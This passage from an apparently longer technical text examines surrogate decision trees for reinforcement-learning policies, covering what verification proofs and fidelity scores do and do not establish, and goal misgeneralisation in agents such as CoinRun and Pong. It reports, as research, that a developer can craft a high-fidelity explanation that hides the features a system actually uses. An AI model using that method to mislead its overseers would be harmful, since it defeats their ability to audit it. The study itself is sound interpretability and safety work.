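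The tree had earned the maximum score in 50 test runs, but the solver found a starting state from which it could lose. When the ball began near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. Bastani and colleagues found that they could fix this by adding a test at the top of the tree that triggers a safer action in this situation, or by making the paddle slightly longer. With either repair, the solver proved that the player never loses.

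In cart-pole, a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. Neither the neural network nor the tree distilled from it was stable, because the reward only required the pole to stay above a certain height. Bastani and colleagues therefore trained another tree on a classical controller that had its own stability guarantee. The stability proof in the third row covers this second tree.

The 10 steps in the second row cover a short part of a task that normally runs for hundreds of steps. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) applies a newer verifier to trees of this kind. The verifier represents a set of states as a box, cuts the box along the tree's tests so that each piece has a single action, moves every piece forward by one step and checks whether any piece has left the safe region. The boxes are slightly larger than the sets of states they represent, so a "safe" verdict is a proof,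 but an "unsafe" verdict may be a false alarm.

König and colleagues trained 21 trees with VIPER to balance the pole and selected three with nearly perfect scores. The verifier proved all three safe for 10 steps but could not prove any of them safe for 200, and they found failing runs for two of them. One of these two trees failed from 12 out of 100 million sampled starts. A test of 1,000 runs would have about a one in 8,000 chance of including such a start. This is a strong argument for proofs over testing, but a proof covers only the stated number of steps in the stated model of the environment.

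### Whose behaviour the proof covers

A proof also covers only the policy that appears in it. Let f be the model of the environment, so that f(s, a) is the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s. The proofs for simplified Pong and cart-pole concern the sequence of states that arises when the tree π̂ chooses every action:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, \hat{\pi}(s_t))$$

If the network π is in control, the states follow s_{t+1} = f(s_t, π(s_t)) instead. The two sequences are the same, and the proof also holds for the network, if the network and the tree choose the same action in every state the tree can reach from the permitted starts. But testing them on a sample of states cannot show that they always agree on these states, because tasks like these have infinitely many states and the failures a proof is supposed to rule out may be as rare as 12 in 100 million.

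Bastani and colleagues checked the original network at the start from which the tree lost simplified Pong, and found that the network did not lose. They add that they have "no way of knowing" whether it loses from other starts. An engineer who took the tree for a description of the network would have looked for a fault that the network did not have. After the repair, the engineer might have believed that the network could never lose, although neither repair changed the network.

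The second mistake can be dangerous, as the corridor example shows. Suppose the distilled tree checks for a person and waits if it finds one. A verifier will quickly prove that the tree never drives towards somebody in the corridor, even when the bulb has failed. If the engineers install the tree in the robot, the residents benefit from that proof, provided the sensors detect people reliably. But if they leave the network in control and file the proof with the robot's safety documents, the robot will still drive on when the light is off, even if someone is there.

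For Atari Pong, the property proved for the tree is hard even to state for the original network. The tree receives seven numbers, such as the position and speed of the ball, and the proof shows that small changes to these numbers will not change its action. The original network receives images of the screen, so Bastani and colleagues had to train a different network on the seven numbers to compare verification times. A verification tool for networks took between 12 seconds and almost 11 minutes on four of five states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. Such delays are the reason for verifying a tree instead, but the resulting proof does not cover the original network.

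One might hope that a tree which nearly always agrees with the network would give a slightly weaker guarantee for the network. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* works out how much weaker. The study distils the policies of a team of simulated drones and verifies, among other things, that the drones rarely collide. If tree and network disagree in a share ε of states and a run lasts H steps, then

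$$p_{\text{network}} \le p_{\text{tree}} + H\varepsilon$$

where p is the probability of a collision during the run. With 200 steps and a disagreement of 2.1%, the last term is 4.2. A probability can never exceed 1, so the bound gives no information. The verified collision probability for the trees was 0.3%, and the safety limit was 1%. To guarantee that the networks also stay within the limit, tree and network could disagree in no more than about one state in 29,000.

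The study therefore ran the original networks in 10,000 simulated missions and measured a collision rate of 0.2%. This is reasonable evidence that the networks are safe in that simulator with random starting positions, but it comes from running the networks and doesn't depend on the tree. The tree and the networks agreed less closely on capturing all the targets, with a verified probability of 43.8% for the tree and a measured rate of 48.2% for the networks.

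*Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) describes an exception, a method for converting a network into a tree that chooses the same action as the network for every possible input. It works for networks whose units output their summed input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each test in the tree checks whether a particular unit is on or off, or which of two actions has the higher score. A branch ends once its tests have narrowed the inputs to a region where one action always has the highest score.

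A proof about such a tree also holds for the network, so engineers can verify the tree and run the network. Verifying the tree was up to 21 times faster than verifying the network in a task where a car has to climb a hill, and twice as fast in cart-pole. But the tree is hard to read, because each test compares a weighted sum of all the inputs with a threshold, which means little to a carer or even to most engineers. Trees that people can read are usually simple because distillation left information out.

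### Where the tree loses information

Some of that information is lost before training starts, when the designers choose which features the tree may test. If the care-home engineers leave the corridor light off the list, the tree cannot test it, however much data they use. In the drone study, trees that used only the 14 raw observations imitated the networks much worse than trees that used 50 features the designers had constructed, such as the distance to the nearest target. The better trees describe the networks' behaviour in the designers' terms, which may not correspond to anything the networks compute.

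Kohler and colleagues let the trees test the difference between two features, such as the player's current position minus the previous one. On Atari games, trees that could test only single features did not come close to the networks' scores, however many nodes they had. They also removed features that never varied, which cut the list for the game *Seaquest* from 172 to 54. Removing these features makes the tree simpler without harming its score. But if a removed feature later varies, the tree cannot respond to it, although the network might.

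Limiting a tree's size removes further detail. Ringer and Tokic capped their trees at 1,024 endpoints, or leaves. In a task where a simulated two-legged robot had to walk, the tree earned less than half of the network's reward, and they think the cap is probably the cause. They then pruned the trees further. Their most successful method removes the branches the tree uses least often and accepts the change if the reward does not drop too much. They warn that some rarely used branches are crucial. A branch for an unusual emergency may not affect the average reward in a limited number of test runs, and the procedure does not check whether the pruned tree still agrees with the network.

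The right training states also depend on whether the tree will replace the network or explain it. After its first round, VIPER collects the states that the tree reaches. This is right if the tree will control the robot, because those are the states it has to handle. If the network stays in control, it reaches different states, and a tree of limited size may have used many of its tests on situations that the network never gets into.

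*MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) goes further in this direction, extending VIPER to teams of agents. Its trees have at most six levels so that people can read them. While building the trees, the method predicts what each agent's finished tree will do and discards training examples in which too few of the trees would match their networks, on the reasoning that one agent's correct action is of little use if its teammates get theirs wrong. Milani and colleagues evaluate the trees by their performance because they intend to deploy them instead of the networks. But for someone who wanted to explain the networks, the discarded examples would be among the most important, since they show where the trees fail to imitate the networks.

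Designers can avoid this problem by learning a tree directly. Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021) warn in *Iterative Bounding MDPs* that a tree fitted to a finished network can be arbitrarily worse than the network. In their method, the agent can test conditions in the current state, such as whether the distance to the resident is below two metres. Each test incurs a small penalty, and the agent must choose its action from the results alone. The resulting pattern of tests and actions is a decision tree. The agent learns with a neural network, but the tree reproduces the learned behaviour exactly and can replace the network afterwards.

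König and colleagues also worked mainly with trees that had learned the task directly, and used the verifier's counterexamples to train them further. In a version of the hill-climbing task, this produced a policy that provably reaches the goal from every permitted start in 53 of 60 attempts. There is no second model, so these proofs apply to the policy itself. Leaving the corridor light off the feature list would only hide a distilled network's dependence on it, but a robot that learned its tree directly from the remaining features could not depend on the light.

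## What a fidelity score measures and what it hides

When a network stays in control and a surrogate only explains it, the usual evidence for the surrogate is a fidelity score. The score is an average over states, so it depends on which ones the engineers include.

### An average over chosen states

The fidelity formula given earlier counts every test state equally. More generally, if d(s) is the probability of drawing state s for the test, fidelity is

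$$F_d = \sum_s d(s)\,\mathbf{1}[\hat{\pi}(s) = \pi(s)]$$

Now sort the states into groups, where group k contains a share p_k of the states and the two models agree in a share F_k of that group:

$$F_d = \sum_k p_k F_k$$

A group that makes up 0.5% of the states can lower the score by at most half a percentage point, however important it is.

Suppose engineers test a surrogate of the care-home robot on 10,000 recorded states. The network brakes in 50 of them, because somebody has stepped in front of the robot, and drives on in the other 9,950. A surrogate that always drives on matches the network in those 9,950 states, so its fidelity is 99.5%, but it is wrong in all 50 states where the robot brakes. On a test set split equally between the two kinds of state, the same surrogate would score 50%.

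Something similar can happen with published scores. *xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) summarises an agent's behaviour as a graph whose nodes are groups of similar states and whose edges are actions. One of the agents had two policies, one for reaching its goal and one that took over when the risk was high. The graphs correctly identified which policy was in control in 94.7% of cases, but the first policy made most of the decisions anyway. The graphs predicted the agent's action only 31.7% of the time.

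Fidelity scores also vary with the conditions in which the agent runs. For an agent without the second policy, the graphs predicted 63.4% of actions in undisturbed runs and 42.8% in runs where an attacker replaced some of the actions. The attack affected both the states and the choice of actions, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the states. Still, the first figure alone would give a poor idea of how well the graphs describe the agent under attack.

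Engineers can restrict the test to states where decisions matter. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a decision tree to imitate a network that relieves overloaded power lines in a simulated grid by switching substation connections. They kept only states in which at least one line was above 85% of its limit. The tree chose the network's preferred action in 78.3% of the test states. But even these states were mostly alike, since one leaf of the tree covered 89.6% of the samples and always gave the same switching command. Dmitruka and Freivalds warn that a surrogate may agree with its network in aggregate and still fail in rare, safety-critical cases.

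They also report that the tree's action was among the network's three highest-ranked actions in 99.9% of the test states. This is reassuring if the tree will replace the network, but less helpful if the tree is meant to explain it, because a reason for taking the network's second-ranked action does not explain why the network took its first.

### From single steps to whole runs

Users usually watch a robot for more than one step. If surrogate and policy agree with probability 0.99 at each step, and disagreements are independent of one another, the probability that a run of 200 steps contains no disagreement is

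$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$$

About 87% of runs would then include at least one moment when the surrogate explains an action the robot did not take. The drone trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* had a fidelity of 97.9%, so by the same calculation only about one run in 70 would have no disagreement.

Real disagreements are unlikely to be independent, because successive states resemble each other. A surrogate that is wrong about one kind of doorway might disagree with the network 40 times in a row there and nowhere else. If the robot meets such a doorway in 5% of its runs, the average is still two disagreements per 200-step run, but 95% of runs have none. Fidelity is 99% whether the errors are scattered or confined to the doorway, although engineers can warn users about a doorway more easily. To distinguish the two cases,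 engineers would have to count the runs without disagreement and look at where the disagreements occur.

### ReShap: higher fidelity, lower reward

Fidelity and reward can rank surrogates in opposite orders. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) trained networks with three standard algorithms (DQN, A2C and PPO) on the Atari games *MsPacman* and *RoadRunner* and on LunarLander, a simulation in which the agent fires engines to land a spacecraft softly. They then recorded the states each network visited and the actions it took over 1,000 runs per task. For the Atari games, another network condensed the screen images into 16 numbers, which served as the features. LunarLander already has eight physical features, such as speed and angle.

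They calculated a Shapley value for each feature, which is the change in the policy's output when that feature becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could be revealed. The Shapley values describe the network and are not used to fit the surrogates.

Qian and colleagues fitted three kinds of surrogate to all the recorded pairs of states and actions. The first is a decision tree. The second, logistic regression, calculates a weighted sum of the features for each action and picks the action with the highest sum. The third, linear regression, calculates a single weighted sum and rounds it to the nearest action number. They then let each surrogate play and compared its reward with the network's:

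| Task | Network | Tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MsPacman* | PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| *MsPacman* | DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| *RoadRunner* | PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| *RoadRunner* | DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| LunarLander | PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| LunarLander | A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| LunarLander | DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

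Linear regression does badly because the action numbers are only labels. In LunarLander, action 1 fires the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine. When left and right are about equally likely, the regression will therefore predict a value near 2, which fires the main engine.

The table omits the A2C networks for the two Atari games because each took the same action throughout. In *MsPacman*, the network chose action 8 in all 173,506 recorded states. The distilled tree has one leaf, "action 8", and matches the network every time. Qian and colleagues call this match trivial and say these results carry no information, although the results would be among the best in a list of fidelity scores alone.

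In the last row of the table, for the DQN network in LunarLander, the tree agreed with the network in 78.0% of states and earned 45.6% of its reward. Logistic regression agreed in only 73.0% of states but earned 198.4% of the network's reward. This is probably partly because fidelity counts every disagreement equally, although firing the wrong engine does more harm just above the ground than high up. ReShap also fits its surrogates only to states from the network's own runs, which leaves them with the weakness that DAgger was designed to fix.

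Qian and colleagues conclude that reward should be the primary measure and fidelity a secondary one. That is sensible for choosing a replacement for the network, but fidelity should come first when choosing an explanation, since a surrogate that earns almost twice the network's reward describes a better policy than the one the network follows. The tree would also explain the wrong action in more than a fifth of states.

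Dmitruka and Freivalds's results support this view. Besides the single tree, they trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of 100 trees. It agreed with the network in 63.3% of test states, 15 percentage points less than the single tree. Yet the forest and the tree earned almost the same average reward, 5,581 and 5,584, so one could not tell from the rewards which was closer to the network. Both earned more than the network's 4,530.

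Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, criticize methods such as VIPER for aiming for reward rather than agreement with the network they explain. On one combat task in the strategy game *StarCraft II*, they found that the success rate of VIPER's explanations dropped to about 40%. Their method subtracts a penalty from the reward when the surrogate's action probabilities differ from the network's. They report that it improved agreement and performance on three *StarCraft II* tasks.

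### The tree that readers see

Qian and colleagues print their trees only to a depth of three, for readability, but report fidelity and reward scores for the full trees. In their LunarLander example, a reader follows three tests, two on vertical speed and one on rotation, and reaches "fire main engine". The full tree may test other features below that point and select a different engine.

Pruning does not always matter much. At one printed leaf of a *MsPacman* tree, the network had chosen the same action in 99.7% of 76,141 states. But the other leaves may be less uniform, so the fidelity of the whole printed tree could be well below the published figure.

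The user study has a similar gap. Qian and colleagues gave 50 participants a *MsPacman* tree and four sets of feature values, and asked which action the tree would choose. They recorded how long each answer took, whether it matched the tree's action, and how much participants trusted the tree on a scale from 1 to 5. The task measures whether people can follow the tree, because someone who reads it perfectly can answer every question correctly even if the network would have chosen a different action. To test whether people understand the network, the researchers would have had to ask which action the network would choose, and include states where the tree and the network disagree.

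Another problem is that the questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, but the published tree tests feature 13 first, so it is unclear which branch participants should have taken.

### Complexity, fidelity and coverage

A surrogate tree that people can read is often not the one that scores well. Poyiadzi and colleagues analyse this as a trade-off between a surrogate's *complexity*, *coverage* and *fidelity*. Complexity is how much a reader has to take in, for instance the number of leaves in a tree. Coverage is the region of inputs for which the surrogate is supposed to hold, and fidelity is measured within that region.

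If the surrogate has to cover every state, higher fidelity usually requires more complexity, but how much more depends on the task. Ringer and Tokic found that their trees for driving a car up a hill never needed more than 340 leaves, even with a limit of 2,048, whereas a limit of 1,024 was probably too low for the walking robot. Designers can also move some of the complexity into the features, which raised fidelity from 78.2% to 97.9% in the drone study. But a single test, such as one on the distance to the nearest target, then depends on a small calculation that the reader doesn't see.

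The alternative is to reduce coverage. Poyiadzi and colleagues draw a sphere around the input they want to explain and fit the surrogate only to 2,000 points inside it. In their experiments, smaller spheres generally allowed simpler surrogates with higher fidelity. But if the sphere is so small that the care-home robot waits everywhere inside it, the surrogate "wait" has perfect fidelity and minimal complexity, yet the carer learns nothing from it.

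The size of the sphere can even reverse an explanation. In one experiment, a surrogate for a neural network that sorted points into two classes gave the first of two features a positive coefficient for the largest sphere and a negative one for smaller spheres. A carer might likewise hear that the robot is more likely to wait when the resident is far away, or less likely, depending on a radius that the explanation does not mention. Poyiadzi and colleagues therefore recommend fitting surrogates for a range of radii. They also refit each surrogate on 500 different samples to see how much its coefficients vary.

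### Close surrogates that miss what makes a network accurate

A surrogate can match a network closely and still lack the part of its behaviour that makes the network worth using. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, demonstrates this with networks that predict numbers. Such predictions rarely agree exactly, so Eshbaugh measures the share of the variation in the network's predictions that a linear surrogate reproduces. With f for the network and g for the surrogate, this is

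$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[(f(x) - g(x))^2]}{\text{Var}(f(x))}$$

For a network that predicted medical insurance costs, λ was 0.92, which looks like a close match. Eshbaugh then used the same kind of measure to compare each model's predictions with the actual costs. The network scored 0.87 and an ordinary linear model trained directly on the data scored 0.78, but the surrogate scored 0.67. Somebody who studied the surrogate to learn why the network predicts so well would be studying a model that predicts worse than the ordinary linear model.

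According to Eshbaugh, the linear surrogate does worse than the network because it leaves out the nonlinear part of the network's behaviour, which is where the network's advantage lies. The surrogate can also do worse than the ordinary linear model because it learns from the network's predictions and copies their errors.

In another experiment, on California house prices, Eshbaugh trained the models on homes in the middle 80% of the income range and also tested them on the top and bottom tenths. In the top tenth, fidelity was about 0.65, nearly the same as in the middle, but the network's typical error rose from 0.52 to 0.93 and the surrogate predicted prices better than the network did. In the bottom tenth, fidelity fell to 0.29, although the network's error hardly changed.

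These are prediction tasks with linear surrogates, so the numbers are weak evidence about robots. But the reason for the results applies to policies too. Fidelity measures how closely the surrogate matches the network, not how well either one does the task. If the care-home robot moves to a new building and its surrogate still scores 99%, that is no evidence that the robot will work well there.

### Faithfulness criteria that disagree

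Fidelity compares only the chosen actions. Other criteria test whether an explanation has picked out the right features, by changing the input and observing how the model's score for its answer responds. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such criteria can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Their proof uses three of them:

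- *Infidelity* applies to explanations that give each feature a weight. It measures how badly the weights predict the change in the model's score when features change. Lower is better.
- *Sufficiency* measures how far the score falls when only the features named as important remain. Lower is better.
- *Comprehensiveness* measures how far the score falls without the named features. Higher is better.

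In their example, a model has four features and a score of 20 when all of them are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. Each of three explanations gives the features different weights and names the two with the highest weights as important:

| Weights | Named features | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
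| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation is the best by one criterion. The weights in the first row exactly match the effect of removing each feature, but features 1 and 2 on their own give a score of only 1. Removing features 3 and 4 therefore lowers the score the most, so the third explanation ranks first on comprehensiveness.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that no criterion is the correct one, because a list of features does not specify what is being claimed about them. Their analysis covers feature weights and lists of important features, but a path through a tree has the same ambiguity. "I waited because somebody was in the corridor" could mean that the robot always waits when somebody is in the corridor, or that it would have driven on if the corridor had been empty. These claims need different tests, and Shanklin and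 colleagues want evaluators to justify their choice by what the explanation is for.

Lenders in the United States must tell rejected loan applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything without the other. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, so the first two factors get 2 points each, and a letter that lists two reasons will name the missed payments and the inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either reason in the letter. If the lender's record of credit use is wrong, the letter gives the applicant no reason to check it.

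### What to report with the score

Fidelity is still useful because engineers can calculate it without understanding anything inside the network, and a low score is strong evidence against a surrogate. A high score can also be informative if readers know which states and which model it refers to.

A good report would describe where the test states came from and how often the network took each action in them. It would also give the score of a surrogate that always chooses the most common action. In the braking example, this baseline scores 99.5%, which shows that the surrogate does no better than the baseline.

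The report should also give a separate score for critical states, using a definition the engineers fixed in advance. Dmitruka and Freivalds used the load on the power lines. Shefin and colleagues call a state safety-critical if the policy chooses an action there whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold. VIPER's weights, which measure how much reward the worst action would lose, could also be used to identify critical states.

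Critical states are often rare, so the number tested also matters. If a surrogate matches the network in all 50 braking states tested, its true rate of disagreement in such states could still be almost 6%, because a surrogate with that rate would pass about one time in 20. Engineers would need around 300 braking states without a disagreement to lower this limit to 1%. The corridor tree that checks for a person would pass even this larger test.

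Finally, the score should be measured on the same model that readers are shown. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) describes a tree that imitates a game-solving program and uses only five of 156 features at each branching point. It matches the program less closely than versions that give small weights to many features. This loss is deliberate, because the features shown are then exactly the ones the tree uses. Qian and colleagues could keep their short printed trees and still report a relevant score by running those trees on the states they had already recorded.

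## The same actions for different reasons

In the corridor example, a tree that tests for a person matches the network in every recorded state, although the network depends on the light. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) proves that a surrogate can have perfect fidelity and still rely on different inputs from the model, and works out when this happens.

### A proof with two features

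Lakkaraju and Bastani divide input features into *desired* ones, which users expect a model to rely on; *prohibited* ones, which users think it should not use; and ones users are indifferent to. An explanation is *acceptable* if it includes the desired features and none of the prohibited ones. An acceptable explanation is *potentially misleading* if the black box it describes is not acceptable.

Their Theorem 3.1 states that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still be potentially misleading. The proof constructs an example with a desired feature x₁ and a prohibited feature x₂. The value of x₁ comes from a normal distribution around zero, and x₂ always equals x₁. The black box B looks only at x₂, and the explanation E looks only at x₁:

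$$B(x_1, x_2) = \mathbf{1}[x_2 \ge 0] \qquad E(x_1, x_2) = \mathbf{1}[x_1 \ge 0]$$

Let L(E, B) be the probability that the two give different answers, so that fidelity is 1 − L(E, B). Because x₂ = x₁,

$$L(E,B) = P\big(\mathbf{1}[x_1 \ge 0] \ne \mathbf{1}[x_2 \ge 0]\big) = P\big(\mathbf{1}[x_1 \ge 0] \ne \mathbf{1}[x_1 \ge 0]\big) = 0$$

Fidelity is therefore 1, although changing x₁ alone would never change the black box's output. An input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1 would reveal the difference, but none occurs in this distribution.

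Real features are rarely identical, but Theorem 3.2 also covers cases where the prohibited features can be reconstructed, at least roughly, from the permitted ones, as a postcode may indicate race. A model that does not take the prohibited features as inputs can then imitate the black box by reconstructing them internally. If a readable and acceptable explanation describes that model well, it will also fit the black box well, and users will see no prohibited feature in the explanation.

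The theorem puts a limit on how badly such an explanation can fit. Let ε_R be the share of inputs on which the black box and the best acceptable model disagree. Let ε_A be the fidelity lost by insisting that the explanation of this acceptable model is itself acceptable. If E is the best explanation of the black box without any restrictions, then some acceptable explanation E₊ satisfies

$$L(E_+, B) \le L(E, B) + 2\varepsilon_R + \varepsilon_A$$

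The proof uses the fact that the rate at which two models disagree is at most the sum of the rates at which each disagrees with a third. If the three terms are 1%, 3% and 0.5%, an acceptable explanation exists with a fidelity of at least 95.5%. Anyone who considers 95% good enough would have no reason to reject it. The theorem implies only that a fidelity score could not rule out this explanation, not that an ordinary fitting procedure will produce it.

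### A robot that slows for floor strips

Suppose the network slows the care-home robot whenever a yellow strip appears on the floor ahead. In the test building, the strips mark where residents cross the robot's route, and the robot happens to reach a strip only when somebody is crossing. The engineers log 1,000 states and fit a tree with a single rule, "person near, so slow".

| Strip near | Person near | Logged states | Network | Tree |
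|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 200 | Slow | Slow |
| No | No | 800 | Normal speed | Normal speed |
| No | Yes | 0 | Normal speed | Slow |
| Yes | No | 0 | Slow | Normal speed |

The tree's fidelity is 100%, both overall and on the 200 states with people.

The care home then sends the robot to a floor without strips, where people are near it just as often. The network never slows down there. In 1,000 states on this floor, the tree matches the network in the 800 without people but in none of the 200 with people, the states where somebody is at risk. Its overall fidelity is 80%. A surrogate that always predicts normal speed would score 100% on this floor, after scoring only 80% in the first building.

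Logging a million states in the first building would not help if strips and people still always occurred together. Suppose instead that a person stood away from the strips in 2 of the 1,000 logged states. The tree's fidelity would be 99.8%, and most engineers would attribute the two errors to the usual imprecision of surrogates. Yet only those two states in the log would show what the network responds to. Engineers should therefore look at each disagreement, especially when there are few.

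### Why several surrogates fit equally well

Two yes-or-no features have four possible combinations, and the log from the first building contains only two of them. A rule with perfect fidelity must match the network on those two but can predict anything on the others. Four rules meet this standard: slow for a person, slow for a strip, slow if both are near, and slow if either is near.

More generally, suppose there are two possible actions, the features have N possible combinations, and the log contains m of them. If the network always takes the same action for a given combination, then 2^(N−m) rules match the log perfectly. For example, ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, so if the log contains 300 of them, 2^724 rules match it perfectly.

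Nearly all of these rules are too complicated to serve as explanations, so preferring simple rules eliminates most of them. But simplicity can't be used to choose between the person and the strip, because a rule based on either needs just one test. A tree-fitting program picks the test that best separates the network's actions. If two tests do this equally well, the choice may depend on the order of the features in the data file or on a random number.

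Lakkaraju and Bastani found similar freedom in real data, using court records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail. They built a set of rules that predicts whether a defendant will flee or commit another crime. It used race and gender but ignored earlier jail terms and missed court dates. They then fitted three explanations to it:

| Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity |
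|---|---|---|
| Not used | Not used | 97.3% |
| Used | Used | 98.9% |
| Not used | Used | 98.2% |

The explanation in the last row leaves out features that the black box uses and includes features that it ignores, yet its fidelity is within a percentage point of the best. Lakkaraju and Bastani produced it deliberately by excluding the prohibited features from the search and adding a bonus for the desired ones. A developer who wanted to hide how a system works could do the same. Law students who saw only this explanation were far more willing to trust the system than those who saw its actual rules.

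Fitting many good surrogates can also be useful. If some test for people and others for strips, engineers know that they can't tell from the log which one the network uses, and they know which combinations of people and strips they need to try on the network itself.

### Goals that coincide during training

Trained agents have made the same kind of mistake as the invented floor-strip robot. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) use the term *goal misgeneralisation* for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues a goal other than the one its designers rewarded.

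Langosco and colleagues' best-known example is the platform game *CoinRun*. The agent starts on the left of each level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still skilfully reached the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

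The agent might have learned to go to the wall or to keep moving right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right every time. The agent also had a component called the critic, which estimates future reward and guides the policy's training. The critic's estimates were highest at the wall and did not discernibly depend on whether the coin was present. An explanation based on the critic would therefore have identified the wall as the goal, but the policy was not pursuing the wall either.

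*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports the same behaviour in a replication. In another replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent picked up the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent did so in 55.50%. An agent that runs through a level will often hit the coin by accident, and the small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

None of these studies fitted a surrogate to the agent, but we can work out roughly what one would have shown. In the training levels, the distance to the coin and the distance to the end wall are almost the same. If the surrogate's feature list had included only the distance to the coin, any change in the agent's behaviour near the end of a level would have looked like a response to the coin.

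The tree would not include a test for whether the coin is on the right, because the answer is always yes and the test would separate nothing. Most of the tree might consist of rules such as "gap ahead, so jump" and "path clear, so go right". These rules would be accurate, but a reader who knows the game would assume that the agent goes right to get the coin. A surrogate of the task would encourage this assumption, because it would correctly include the 10-point reward for reaching the coin.

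### A tree that exposed the problem

In the video game Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that agents can play it by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a small delay, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are correlated at 0.996.

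Here a surrogate fitted to ordinary games did identify the right feature. Delfosse and colleagues trained a small network on the positions of the objects and the relations between them, then used VIPER to distill it into a decision tree. The tree based its action on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. To check this, they made the opponent's paddle invisible while leaving it in play, and the agent's score fell to the level of random play.

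Networks that learned from screen images failed in the same way. The explanations for these networks were importance maps, which show the parts of the image that affect the decision. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested that the networks were playing sensibly.

So distillation can reveal a wrong reason if the surrogate's inputs include the feature the policy relies on and that feature fits the data better than its substitutes. The opponent's small delay may have helped by making its paddle's height slightly different from the ball's. If Delfosse and colleagues had left the opponent's paddle out of the surrogate's inputs, a tree that used the ball's height could probably have imitated the network almost as well, as we would expect from Theorem 3.2.

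The researchers retrained the agent without the opponent's paddle in its inputs. The new agent could play when the paddle was invisible. In ordinary Pong, it scored 17.5 on average, compared with 17.2 for the agent that had watched the paddle, so no one could tell from the scores that the two agents played for different reasons.

*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes another tree that exposed a mistake. An agent had to get around a pool of lava to reach a goal. Its tree showed that it had learned only to avoid stepping into lava and to keep an empty space on its left, which made it follow the wall. This was enough to solve the training environment. The tree was the agent's policy rather than a surrogate, so it was direct evidence of how the agent chose its actions.

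### Later tests on games and mazes

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, extended the Pong test to other Atari games. They ran trained agents on modified versions of the games that should be easier, or at least no harder. In one version of Pong, the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball. Pong scores range from −21 to 21. On this version, the scores of networks trained with DQN dropped from 19 to −15 and with PPO from 18 to −15, but with IMPALA only from 9 to 6.

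In *Freeway*, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. When all the cars stood still, DQN's score fell from 27 in the original game to 0, while IMPALA's rose from 33 to 35. An observer who had seen only the original game might explain that DQN crosses when there is a gap in the traffic, and would then expect it to cross easily when the traffic stops.

Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents select "the right actions for the wrong reasons". They also tested people on 15 of the changed games. People's scores improved on 13, so it is unlikely that the changes made the games harder. However, an agent's low score on a changed game shows only that the agent depended on something that changed, not which feature it depended on, and some networks may have produced arbitrary actions on unfamiliar screens.

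Agents' behaviour outside training can be predictable. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, some with one target and others with two in succession. Each agent then had to choose between two objects in mazes unlike those in training. Brown and Young scored how strongly each agent preferred each object. Among pairs not used to calculate the scores, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of cases.

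Agents trained to find one target and then another were still attracted to features of the first, even when the second target lacked them. An agent that learned to find red crosses and then black rings may therefore still be drawn to red crosses. A surrogate fitted to its runs in the second stage could not reveal this, because those mazes contain no red crosses.

It is also hard to guess which of two correlated features a network will use. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour.

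### Simplified networks outside their data

A surrogate can also be the network itself with some parts simplified, which researchers often use to study the inside of a network. One might expect this kind of surrogate to stay closer to the original than a separate tree does, because it keeps much of the network. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on transformers, the type of network used in most language models.

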